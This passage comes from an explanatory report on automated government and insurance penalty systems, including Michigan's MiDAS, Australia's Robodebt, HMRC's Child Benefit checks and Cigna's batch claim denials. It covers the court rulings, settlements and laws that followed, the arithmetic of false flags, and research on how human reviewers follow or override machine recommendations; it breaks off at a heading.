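Both deceptions affected people who were in a position to object. The Department of Social Services had the lawyers who doubted averaging, and the department running Robodebt resumed the online system after the Ombudsman reported. No one can know whether accurate information would have stopped the scheme. The findings also cover specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, so they don't explain everyone's silence. In 2018 the head of the department running Robodebt raised doubts about the scheme's lawfulness with the chief lawyer, but averaging continued into 2019.

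In New Zealand, a ministry staff member raised the problem with the Winter Energy Payment on 30 April 2026, but senior leaders first heard of it on 13 August, the Otago Daily Times reports. For those 15 weeks the ministry treated questions from staff and clients as separate concerns. Its standard answer, that the system was following the law, was correct, so the delay required no deception, and nobody had to admit a mistake or pass the question up. The ministry's review concluded that the first queries should have led it to check whether the law matched the policy. The ministry repaid people within weeks of its senior leaders learning of the problem.

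### Auditors and journalists

Michigan's audits came too late to stop the automatic findings. The Michigan Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists the MiDAS audit in February 2016 and the audit of services to claimants that April. The Sixth Circuit also places the auditor's criticism after the automatic findings were switched off. A judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dates the Auditor General's report to June 2015, two months before the switch-off, but that date is probably wrong.

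The audits still mattered because they put official numbers on complaints that the agency had been able to treat as anecdotes. The agency said it generally agreed with the first audit and had already made or started most of the changes. Its own review of cases the computer had decided alone became public only in December 2016, 16 months after the switch-off.

Outside watchdogs depend on what agencies tell them, as Australia's Ombudsman discovered, and they tend to report late. The National Audit Office published its account of the Child Benefit rollout eight months after HMRC had stopped opening enquiries. The account explains the failure far better than the press coverage did, but almost all the eligible families had their money back by the time it was published.

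Journalists were quicker, mainly because they spoke to people who worked with claimants. In August 2015 Gray told Michigan Public that, in his experience, more than 90% of those accused were innocent. His estimate was based on people who had sought legal help, so it could easily have been skewed, but it was close to the 93% that the state later found. He had also tried to contact the agency but got no reply. He and a colleague had sent their concerns to the US Department of Labor as well, which may have helped prompt the federal review.

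The effect of press coverage is hard to separate from that of other pressure. Local television had been reporting on false accusations in Michigan for months, and a lawsuit had already begun, when the director acted. In Britain, the first media reports and questions from MPs came in mid-October, just as HMRC noticed the calls. Public criticism interrupted Robodebt's online phase in 2017 but did not end the averaging.

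Reporters could rarely see how an agency had reached its decisions. The Detroit Free Press found the fault in Michigan's transferred data through a public records request. Gongwer, a news service that covers the state's government, asked for key staff members' messages and received fee estimates of many thousands of dollars. It concluded that there had "never really been a public airing of who knew what and when".

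### Lawsuits

Courts ended or changed the longest-lasting errors, in Australia, Telangana and South Africa. An agency can ignore a complaint or an unfavourable newspaper story, but a lawsuit can force it to respond. However, a suit requires someone who has discovered the penalty, can find a lawyer and is willing to spend years on a case that may be worth a few thousand dollars. In Michigan, demand for help was so high that Gray's project had stopped taking new clients by August 2015.

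In Michigan, lawsuits did more to address past penalties than to change the system. Claimants filed a class action in state court in 2015 over questionnaires that people never saw, according to the Associated Press (2017). In a separate case, a federal judge ordered the state in January 2017 to stop collecting the debts. By then, the agency had kept pursuing people for 17 months after it lost confidence in the automatic findings behind many of those debts.

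The public learned of Geskey's warnings, the director's emails to federal officials and the bankruptcy unit's lack of checks largely because five claimants sued and their lawyers could question officials under oath. The testimony is partial, since the witnesses were defending themselves or their employer, but it revealed much that Gongwer's records request had not.

### Savings targets and penalty income

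The common criticism that agencies were slow to look for errors because they wanted the money remains an inference in Michigan. Gray told Michigan Public he was worried that the agency was producing determinations "in order to pull down more federal dollars", but he also thought the system's creators had the right intentions. Michigan Public reported that Sander Levin, the member of Congress who pressed for a wider review, also wanted a full audit of the penalty fund.

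The timing fits the accusation only partly. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off the automatic findings while the fund was still growing, which would be odd if income was its main concern. But it kept collecting on the old findings, and didn't review all of them until it came under outside pressure. In May 2017 it still had cases to review that were up to three and a half years old. A wish to protect its income could explain this, but so could embarrassment or a shortage of staff.

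The role of money is clearer in Australia, at least in the design of the scheme. The department dropped the employer checks to save money, and the government had already counted the savings in its budget. Admitting that averaging was unlawful would have left a gap in that budget and exposed the government to refunds, so officials had a strong reason to avoid asking whether it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials misled others, but the link between their conduct and the savings target is only an inference, though a reasonable one.

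In Britain, the National Audit Office concluded that HMRC's focus on detecting fraud had led it to pay too little attention to eligible claimants. Managers monitored losses prevented and the numbers of compliant and non-compliant claims, but had no targets for how claimants fared. Even so, HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, and made it easier for parents to prove their eligibility, which probably reduced its savings. This suggests that the focus on fraud delayed HMRC in noticing the errors more than in correcting them.

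The Otago Daily Times reported that opposition politicians in New Zealand blamed the failures there on rushed lawmaking and the loss of up to 700 jobs at the ministry. Fewer staff and less time could have contributed to both the drafting mistake and the backlog. But the ministry had always intended to pay the pensioners, so a wish to save money doesn't explain why their questions took 15 weeks to reach its leaders.

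## What courts, settlements and statutes have done

Courts ruled against these schemes for reasons that would apply equally if a clerk had done the same thing by hand. Judges in Michigan objected to the lack of notice and a hearing, an Australian court to the lack of evidence, and a South African court to rules that shut out people who qualified. None of these courts held that a computer may never penalise someone. The duty to have a person check a case comes from statutes, several of which would not have covered the systems in Michigan and Australia.

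### Michigan: penalties without notice or a hearing

The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process, which normally means telling the person first and giving them a chance to respond. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided whether five claimants could sue six officials of Michigan's unemployment agency on that ground. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established.

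The judges weighed the claimants' interest in their benefits, wages and tax refunds, the risk that the agency's procedures would go wrong, and what better procedures would cost the state. They relied on the 93% error rate to assess the risk. The claimants attributed that figure to the state's Auditor General, but it came from the agency's own first review. The judges accepted that saving staff time was a legitimate aim, but didn't think it was strong enough to excuse taking money without adequate notice.

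The officials replied that anyone accused could appeal, but the claimants alleged that their right to benefits ended as soon as the software found fraud, before any hearing. American law sometimes accepts a remedy after the loss when an employee does something random and unauthorised that the state could not have foreseen. The state can foresee what a programmed rule will do, so it can hold the hearing first.

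The officials also argued that no earlier case had dealt with software like this, and that MiDAS, rather than they, had made the false findings. The Sixth Circuit answered that the first argument would let officials escape liability for unconstitutional acts simply by using new technology. It answered the second by saying that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that the officials had put the system in place, overseen it and enforced its findings.

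When the judges ruled in 2019, they had to take the claimants' allegations as true. By 2023 they had evidence, and a lower court had refused to let the case go ahead as a class action. The four remaining claimants turned out to have lost money only months or years after the agency sent its notices. In the 2023 opinion on FindLaw, the judges granted the last two officials immunity because no earlier case had clearly forbidden that sequence. They did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were lawful, and they said they did not doubt their 2019 ruling.

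The federal case therefore gives more protection to people whose benefits stop without warning than to people billed after their benefits have ended. MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so many of the people it accused were in the second group.

A second group of claimants did better under Michigan's own constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court described how the agency had treated Grant Bauserman, who drew benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested online within the deadline. The agency passed his protest to the state's hearing system, which sent it back, and on 16 June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. It eventually looked at the information he had sent, declared its accusations "null and void" on 30 September, and returned the money.

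Bauserman answered the agency's notices on time, but it took his money before anyone dealt with his answer. His case suggests that the right to appeal did not reliably protect even people who paid attention to their mail.

The agency argued that Bauserman couldn't claim damages because unemployment law already gave him a way to appeal. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed, four to three. It held that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or another branch already provides a remedy at least as protective. Unemployment appeals did not meet that standard because they decide whether someone was entitled to benefits, while Bauserman's complaint was about how the agency had taken his property. Because he was suing the agency itself, the immunity that protected individual officials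 in federal court could not defeat his claim.

Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages, and that the majority had given lawmakers no way to know which remedies a court would consider adequate. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages under it. The objection about predictability has some force, but the alternative would have left people like Bauserman with a refund and no compensation for the months they went without their money. The ruling decided only that he could sue, and the state agreed to a settlement three months later, so no court ever tried the facts.

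In a separate case, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the agency must begin a fraud case with an original determination. The agency had instead issued "redeterminations", including both of Bauserman's notices, as if it were revising earlier decisions. Under Michigan's procedure, a person can ask the agency to review a determination before going to a judge, but must take a redetermination straight to the judge. People who received redeterminations first therefore lost one chance to have their case reviewed.

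### Australia: no evidence of a debt

Deanna Amato, a former student, learned that the government had taken about A$1,700 of her tax refund towards a debt of A$2,754 raised under Robodebt. She sued in the Federal Court, and on 27 November 2019 the government agreed to orders declaring that it had no valid basis for the debt.

An average of a person's earnings proves an overpayment only if other evidence shows that those earnings were steady. The official responsible for Amato's debt had no such evidence, so could not properly have been satisfied that she owed the money. Without a valid debt, the government had no right to take her refund. The 10% recovery fee also had no legal basis, because nothing showed that she had withheld information or misreported her income.

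The ground in Amato goes further than the one in Michigan. MiDAS might have satisfied the judges there if it had sent clear letters to the right addresses and waited for a hearing. Better letters would not have made Amato's debt lawful, because a person's failure to reply is not evidence of what they earned in a given fortnight. Involving an official would not have helped either, since the averaged debts that staff raised in 2015 had the same defect.

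The legality of averaging took a long time to come before a court. When an earlier challenger, Madeleine Masterton, sued, the department cancelled her debt, which left the judges little to decide. In Amato's case the government conceded, so the court never had to weigh a defence of averaging. The concession was still decisive because the same reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of other debts.

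### South Africa: rules that excluded people who qualified

The South African case challenged the grant rules themselves. The constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must provide step by step within its available resources. Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, argued that the regulations for the Social Relief of Distress grant excluded the people the grant was meant for. On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed.

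In law, a government measure must be rational, meaning sensibly connected to its purpose. The grant was meant to help people with no means of support, and neither a month's bank deposits nor out-of-date employment records reliably identify them. The court also objected to making people apply online, which excluded some of the poorest, and to the rule against new evidence on appeal.

In South Africa, a refusal could be unlawful even if it was based on correct data, explained in a clear letter and followed the regulations exactly. The state's limited budget is a better argument for a smaller grant or a lower income limit than for a test that picks out the wrong people.

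The government soon applied for leave to appeal. In South Africa, such an application normally suspends a court's order until the courts rule on the application, so the applicants' victory did not in itself restore anyone's grant.

### Michigan's $20 million

The state announced the settlement in Bauserman's case on 20 October 2022, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people shared the $20 million. That is an average of $6,250 each before lawyers' fees, about three times the average $2,100 refund from the agency's first review. Michael Pitt, the claimants' lawyer, said that everyone in the class would get "more than 100 percent of their losses", and that people who had suffered a traumatic event would get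 substantially more.

Most class members probably got much less than the average. *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, from the law firm Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, lists a newspaper headline about cheques for $1,600. Paying that amount to all 3,200 people would have cost about $5.1 million, leaving the rest of the settlement for hardship payments, larger losses and fees.

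The settlement was fairly generous to the people it covered, but it covered fewer than one in ten of the roughly 35,000 people wrongly accused.

The filing deadline excluded many of the others. A claim against the state had to begin within six months, and an appeals court had at first thrown out the whole case as too late. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the six months ran from the day the agency first took a person's money. This saved the claims of Bauserman and Teddy Broe, but Karl Williams, who had sued with them, was still too late.

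The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) explains that the class could include only people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. By then MiDAS had been running for 17 months. Someone who lost a tax refund in February 2015 was excluded, even if the agency took a second refund a year later. The people harmed earliest were the least likely to qualify, and many of them could not have known in time that the system was at fault.

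The class also excluded people who had been accused but had never paid, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Computer-Automated Job Fraud Claims Cost Michigan $20 Million* (2023) reported that more than 8,000 people stood to receive money at preliminary approval. Neither side publicly explained why the final number was much smaller, though the lawyers and the agency were still working out at preliminary approval who had paid what, and when.

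People outside the class could still get back what the agency had taken. But a refund years later does not undo an eviction or a bankruptcy. Carr writes that many people spent their refunds on legal fees from their appeals, and that some were still failing credit checks. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose name is on the federal case, alleged that she lost her home after the agency refused her new claim because of the fraud finding. No agency official had to pay damages in that case.

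### Australia's two settlements

Katherine Prygodicz led the first Australian class action, alleging that the government had unjustly enriched itself and been negligent. The parties settled in 2020, and the court approved the settlement on 11 June 2021. The government paid about A$112 million in 2022, on top of refunding the debts. That averages about A$294 for each of the 381,000 people who had lost money, or 15% of the average amount taken. The payment mainly compensated people for the time they had been without their money. Those who had received a false debt but never paid it got nothing.

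The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In September 2024, long after the deadline, two other group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the settlement. The government settled before any court had ruled on the appeal, although The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* calls it successful. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* records that the government admitted no liability.

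Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new robodebt class action settlement on 23 June 2026. The government is to pay A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Omni Bridgeway, which had financed the case, asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation, and the eight people who led the two actions asked for A$200,000 between them. That would leave A$403.55 million for the people harmed. Lawyers, the funder and administration would then account for about a quarter of the full A$548.5 million.

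Registered group members can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The notice proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid a false debt. People who had never paid, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the sum taken, could get A$350 to A$1,000 if they proved a further loss. An assessment can cover larger financial losses, up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience, and up to A$50,000 for an injury or psychiatric illness. These figures predate the court's approval. An assessed payment may be less than the loss if claims exceed the fund.

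The fixed payments will probably arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first assessed payments in mid-2028. Someone whose debt dates from 2016 could therefore wait 12 years. People with the worst injuries will wait longest because only an assessed payment can cover those injuries.

About 125,000 people registered, at most 29% of those with debts based on averaging. The rest get nothing from the second settlement and can no longer sue unless they opted out. They had been notified by post, email, text message or the myGov portal, and the court later let people register up to ten weeks after the March 2026 deadline. A class action has to end at some point, and these people had already received their refunds. But the settlement counts a failure to respond as a decision not to claim, and some people must have missed the notices for the same reasons they missed the original Robodebt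 letters.

The settlement also bound the 202,000 group members whose debts the government had worked out from their own records, but they again received nothing.

The table compares the payments. The averages for the second Australian settlement assume the deductions that the notice proposed.

| | Michigan | Australia, first settlement | Australia, second settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final approval | 29 January 2024 | 11 June 2021 | 23 June 2026 |
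| Compensation | $20 million | A$112 million | A$475 million |
| People sharing it | About 3,200 | Up to 381,000 | About 125,000 |
| Average for each of them | $6,250 before fees | A$294 | A$3,230 |
| Average across everyone wrongly penalised | About $570 | About A$260 | About A$930 |

The last row uses 35,000 people for Michigan and 433,000 for Australia. It shows how much a government's cost depends on who manages to claim. Michigan paid each class member well, but the whole settlement cost less than a fifth of what the state's penalty fund had gained in four years.

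### An American law on acting on a match

Since 1988, the United States has had a rule against penalising people on an unverified data match. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act applies when computer records are compared to check eligibility for a federal benefit or recover a payment, and at least one set of records belongs to a federal agency. The agency may not stop, reduce or refuse a payment because of a match until it has independently verified the information. It must then tell the person what it found and how to contest it, and wait for the reply period to end, which is 30 days unless the benefit programme sets its own deadline.

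The act also defines verification, and Congress wrote that definition, which covers the main errors in these schemes, a quarter of a century before most of them began. Where relevant, the agency has to confirm the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had access to it for their own use, and when they had it. Income averaging fails on the last point because it assumes when someone earned the money instead of checking. The South African bank check would often fail on the second, because the woman who lets a friend use her account has a deposit but no income. The same requirement would have protected a Telangana widow whose file listed another man's car.

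An agency's data integrity board, a group of its own senior officials, can waive the act's verification requirement for certain simple information if it is confident the data are accurate. A larger gap is that the act does not cover a state comparing its own files, because that requires no federal records. MiDAS used some federal data, but the match that caused the most trouble was between Michigan's own wage records and benefit claims.

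### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies whether the software is a neural network or a simple formula that divides a salary by 26.

The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards for the person's rights. The last exception matters most here, because a government that wants to automate its penalties can usually pass a law. The regulation lists specific safeguards for the first two exceptions but not for this one.

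The word "solely" is the other weak point, since an agency could have an official approve every flag and then claim that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

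The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning also fits a fraud flag that officials almost always follow. Michigan's referred cases, where staff applied the same logic trees as the software, would be a good example. It is less clear how heavily an official must rely on a flag before the flag counts as the decision, and an agency could cite the flags its staff had dropped to argue that they don't simply follow the software.

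### Whether fixed rules count as AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 specifies what a human check must involve. It classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to decide whether people can get essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Article 14 requires the designers of such a system to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

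Most of the systems described so far would probably fall outside the act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's formula, New Zealand's deadline rule and HMRC's search for missing return flights inferred nothing in this sense.

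The exclusion almost certainly applies to Michigan's system, because the agency's staff wrote each branch of its logic tree and the software followed those branches without working out anything new. The case is slightly more arguable because the preamble also mentions systems that reason from encoded knowledge, and a logic tree is a simple way to encode what an expert would do.

Telangana's Samagra Vedika would qualify more easily, because it uses machine learning to match records. The act exempts narrow procedural tasks from its high-risk rules, but not systems that profile people. A supplier might argue that linking records is such a task, but the state used the resulting profiles to judge eligibility. California's fraud scores would be covered if a statistical model produced them, but not if somebody set the points by hand.

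The definition makes sense for a law about AI that was not meant to regulate every spreadsheet, but it lets an authority avoid Article 14 by choosing a simpler tool. Article 22 of the privacy regulation covers both kinds of tool, so it is the more useful protection for people affected in Europe.

Article 14 isn't yet in force for high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties, which had been due to start that August. Benefit systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI built into products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028.

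### Changes in Michigan

Michigan's governor signed a law in January 2017 requiring a person to verify fraud, according to an Associated Press report in WNMU-FM's *Michigan bars adjudicating fraud cases without human OK* (2017). MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016) summarises the bill as barring the agency from imposing a penalty because of a "computer identified discrepancy" unless one of its staff has examined evidence that the person acted intentionally. The law protects employers as well as claimants, and it passed the state's House of Representatives by 108 votes to none.

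The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) also forbids the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to reduce someone's benefit by averaging their quarterly wages across the weeks. This ban may be more valuable than the requirement that an official examine the evidence, because without it the official could still accept an average. The agency made similar commitments in February 2017 to settle a federal lawsuit. The law and the settlement largely confirmed what the agency had been doing since it turned off the automatic findings.

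Since July 2026, people who the agency has decided owe money have been able to apply for up to four hardship waivers a year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment law changes this week* (2026). This newest change comes from the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 238* (2024), which the governor approved in January 2025. The act keeps the 30-day limit for challenging a determination, so a person who never saw the notice still has to show good cause for a late appeal.

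Legislators have since proposed changes in opposite directions. A group of 2025 bills would require more human review of fraud findings and make overpayments harder to reclaim, according to a machine-written summary in MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 5394* (2025). The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5098* (2025), introduced that October, would prohibit the agency from stopping its use of fraud-detection software "for any period of time", except for routine maintenance.

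The second proposal responds to the billions the agency paid to fraudsters during the pandemic. But in August 2015 the agency limited the damage from MiDAS by turning part of it off. To do the same under this bill, a director who found a similar fault would have to argue that she was switching off only the penalties, not the detection, or that fixing a system that accused innocent people was routine maintenance.

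### Changes in Australia, Britain and New Zealand

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a law on automated government decisions, with clear ways to challenge them and plain explanations of how they work. The Australian government accepted this in principle in November 2023 and began a public consultation a year later, but has not yet passed the law. From 10 December 2026, a narrower rule will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they let computers make or substantially assist. That might help journalists or lawyers find a similar scheme, but few people who receive a debt letter will have read the policy.

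Australian law already lets a computer make many social security decisions, and treats each as the decision of the head of the department. This did not make Robodebt lawful, because the law on what counts as a debt applied whether a person or a computer made the decision. The promised law could add a duty to involve a person, but Amato's case shows that a clear legal test for the penalty can be just as important.

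Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has now relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions in most situations and keeps the old restrictions mainly for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that make such decisions must tell people about them and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

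The act improves on the old law in one respect. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an official who merely clicks through a list should not count. HMRC maintains that staff, not software, suspended the Child Benefit payments in 2025. Under the new wording, a court could ask what those staff knew about each family before suspending its payments.

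But the right to human review now generally applies after the decision. That may be enough for someone refused a shop's credit card, who loses little by waiting. A parent who could lose a benefit needs the review before the decision, and the act does not guarantee that.

New Zealand has widened its welfare ministry's legal powers to automate decisions. In 2026 the ministry's computer stopped the Winter Energy Payment, as the statute required. New Zealand's courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a pensioner who sued over the lost payment would have had a weaker case than Bauserman or Amato, even though the government agreed that she should have been paid.

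## What a human check must do to prevent wrongful penalties

Laws that require a human check rarely state how many false flags the check must catch. Even a fairly accurate system can flag more innocent people than guilty ones, because there are usually far more innocent people.

### The arithmetic of false flags

Precision depends on how many people are ineligible, how many of those the system detects, and how many eligible people it flags by mistake (the false-flag rate):

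> precision = (share ineligible × detection rate) ÷ (share ineligible × detection rate + share eligible × false-flag rate)

Suppose an agency screens one million people, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are ineligible. The system detects 90% of these, which gives 9,000 correct flags. It also flags 2% of the 990,000 eligible people, which gives 19,800 false ones. Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flags, or 31%, are correct, even though the system doesn't flag 98% of eligible people.

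If 10% of the million were ineligible, the same system would produce 90,000 correct flags and 18,000 false ones, so 83% of its flags would be correct. An agency therefore can't assume that a system that worked on suspicious cases will work on everyone. Australia took this risk when Robodebt extended reviews from the most suspicious files to hundreds of thousands of less suspicious ones.

Suppose officials examine every flag in the original example and drop 80% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones. Precision rises to 68%. The check spares 15,840 eligible people but lets 450 ineligible ones keep their money. The table compares this check with other arrangements.

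| Arrangement | Correct flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Nominal review that drops 10% of the false flags | 9,000 | 17,820 | 34% |
| Check that drops 80% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones | 8,550 | 3,960 | 68% |
| The same check, followed by an equally good one that uses different evidence | About 8,120 | About 790 | 91% |

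The extra check in the last row can come from another official or from the person affected, such as a parent who gets a letter before losing any money and replies with a bank statement. But the two checks must catch different mistakes. If an official looks at averaged wages twice, the same people will be wrongly penalised both times.

Real systems can do worse than the example. A Danish model is used to find benefit claimants who have moved abroad, and Amnesty International found that 90% of the cases it led officials to open were not fraudulent (Fortune, 2024). In HMRC's pilot, which had much the same aim, 54% of matches were correct. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because HMRC counted every ineligible claim as a correct match, whether or not the claimant had been dishonest.

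### What the check costs

Michigan's first review covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. At an assumed 30 minutes each, checking them beforehand would have taken about 11,200 hours, or roughly seven staff for a year. Checking all 67,739 cases would have taken about 21 staff for a year. At an assumed $50 an hour, that would have cost about $1.7 million.

Michigan later paid $20 million to settle the class action, on top of refunds. That sum would have paid for almost six hours of review per case. Half an hour is enough to open the wage records and call the claimant, but not to follow up with an employer who doesn't answer.

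Robodebt's checks would have cost more, because officers would have had to get payroll records from employers. But the two Australian settlements cost about A$660 million beyond the refunds. That is roughly A$1,500 for each of the 433,000 people with averaged debts, more than the gross saving of about A$1,270 that the department had expected from each review.

HMRC could also have afforded more checking. It forecast savings of £389 million at a cost of £28 million, a return of 14 to 1, according to the National Audit Office. Both figures included some smaller Child Benefit work. Doubling the cost would still have left a return of about 7 to 1, more than twice the minimum the government usually expects.

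These comparisons overstate how much a human check saves agencies, because agencies often don't pay for redress. HMRC paid only £3,200 in compensation for its first rollout. An agency that counts only what it expects to pay out may find it cheaper to penalise everyone it flags and correct the few who complain.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds a claim

That calculation is unusually easy to see at Cigna, a large American health insurer, because reporters at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained its internal documents. Cigna is a private company refusing to pay medical bills, so it is subject to different laws than public benefits are, but the process is similar.

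Cigna used a computer to check each claim against a fixed list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Its doctors then signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At ten minutes a claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours instead of about 100.

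An ordinary refusal went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. That expense protected patients until doctors could refuse claims in bulk, which made small claims worth refusing. Cigna expected that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 each. Reviewing those claims properly would have cost at least as much as Cigna saved. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

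Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. That is a fair point, although the patient may still have to pay the bill. Two Cigna members have since sued, arguing that California law requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, and Cigna answered that it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist.

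Nobody has published the share of Cigna's batch refusals that were wrong. ProPublica reports that a member of Congress cited appeals that overturned about 80% of another set of Cigna's refusals. But those appeals concerned requests for approval before treatment, so the figure can't be applied to the batch refusals.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials in the Netherlands had more time than Cigna's doctors but lacked information. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of containing errors. Staff then examined the high-scoring applications by hand, reportedly without learning what had raised the score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, according to DutchNews.nl (2021).

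The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families, and the scandal brought down the government. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes the false accusations to the model, but it is unclear how many of these families the model selected.

An official who receives a file marked high-risk, with no explanation, can't tell whether the score reflects a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. She is likely to search the file for something wrong, and an application full of dates, hours and fees will often contain a mistake. If she knew that citizenship had raised the score, she could ignore that factor or report it to someone who could remove it.

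### How people follow and override machines

Studies of how people respond when they can disagree with a machine have had varied results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Telangana's rules similarly made it harder for officials to overrule a match.

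In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice from a decision aid in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets probably differ from the public in several ways, so this doesn't show that training would help welfare staff as much.

A warning may not help much. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how well a chosen job applicant had done at arithmetic or how much a chosen borrower had repaid. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic"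 one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both models equally often. They had some reason to follow the generic model, since it predicted performance more accurately (about 91% against 85%) and they earned more for good choices. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

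Laboratory results may exaggerate how readily people defer to machines at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four studies that found no bias used experts doing work they knew. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticises the field's reliance on artificial tasks and proxy measures.

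Welfare officials know their work, so they should do better than online workers paid by the task. But an agency can lose that advantage by rewarding speed, as Cigna did when it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many refusals each had handled.

Judges don't accept every recommendation. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of research on judges and risk scores, cites a trial in which judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time and a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. But judges who feel free to disagree may still do so for bad reasons. In another study the review cites, a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm.

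The strongest evidence for human judgement comes from an American child protection agency. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that a child would be taken into foster care.

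Children had 21% fewer injury-related hospital admissions when social workers could see the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The workers didn't simply visit the families with the highest scores. The score drew on past child welfare records, but the workers also knew what the caller had just alleged. Their notes suggest that having the score freed them to discuss what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

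### Ben Green's objection

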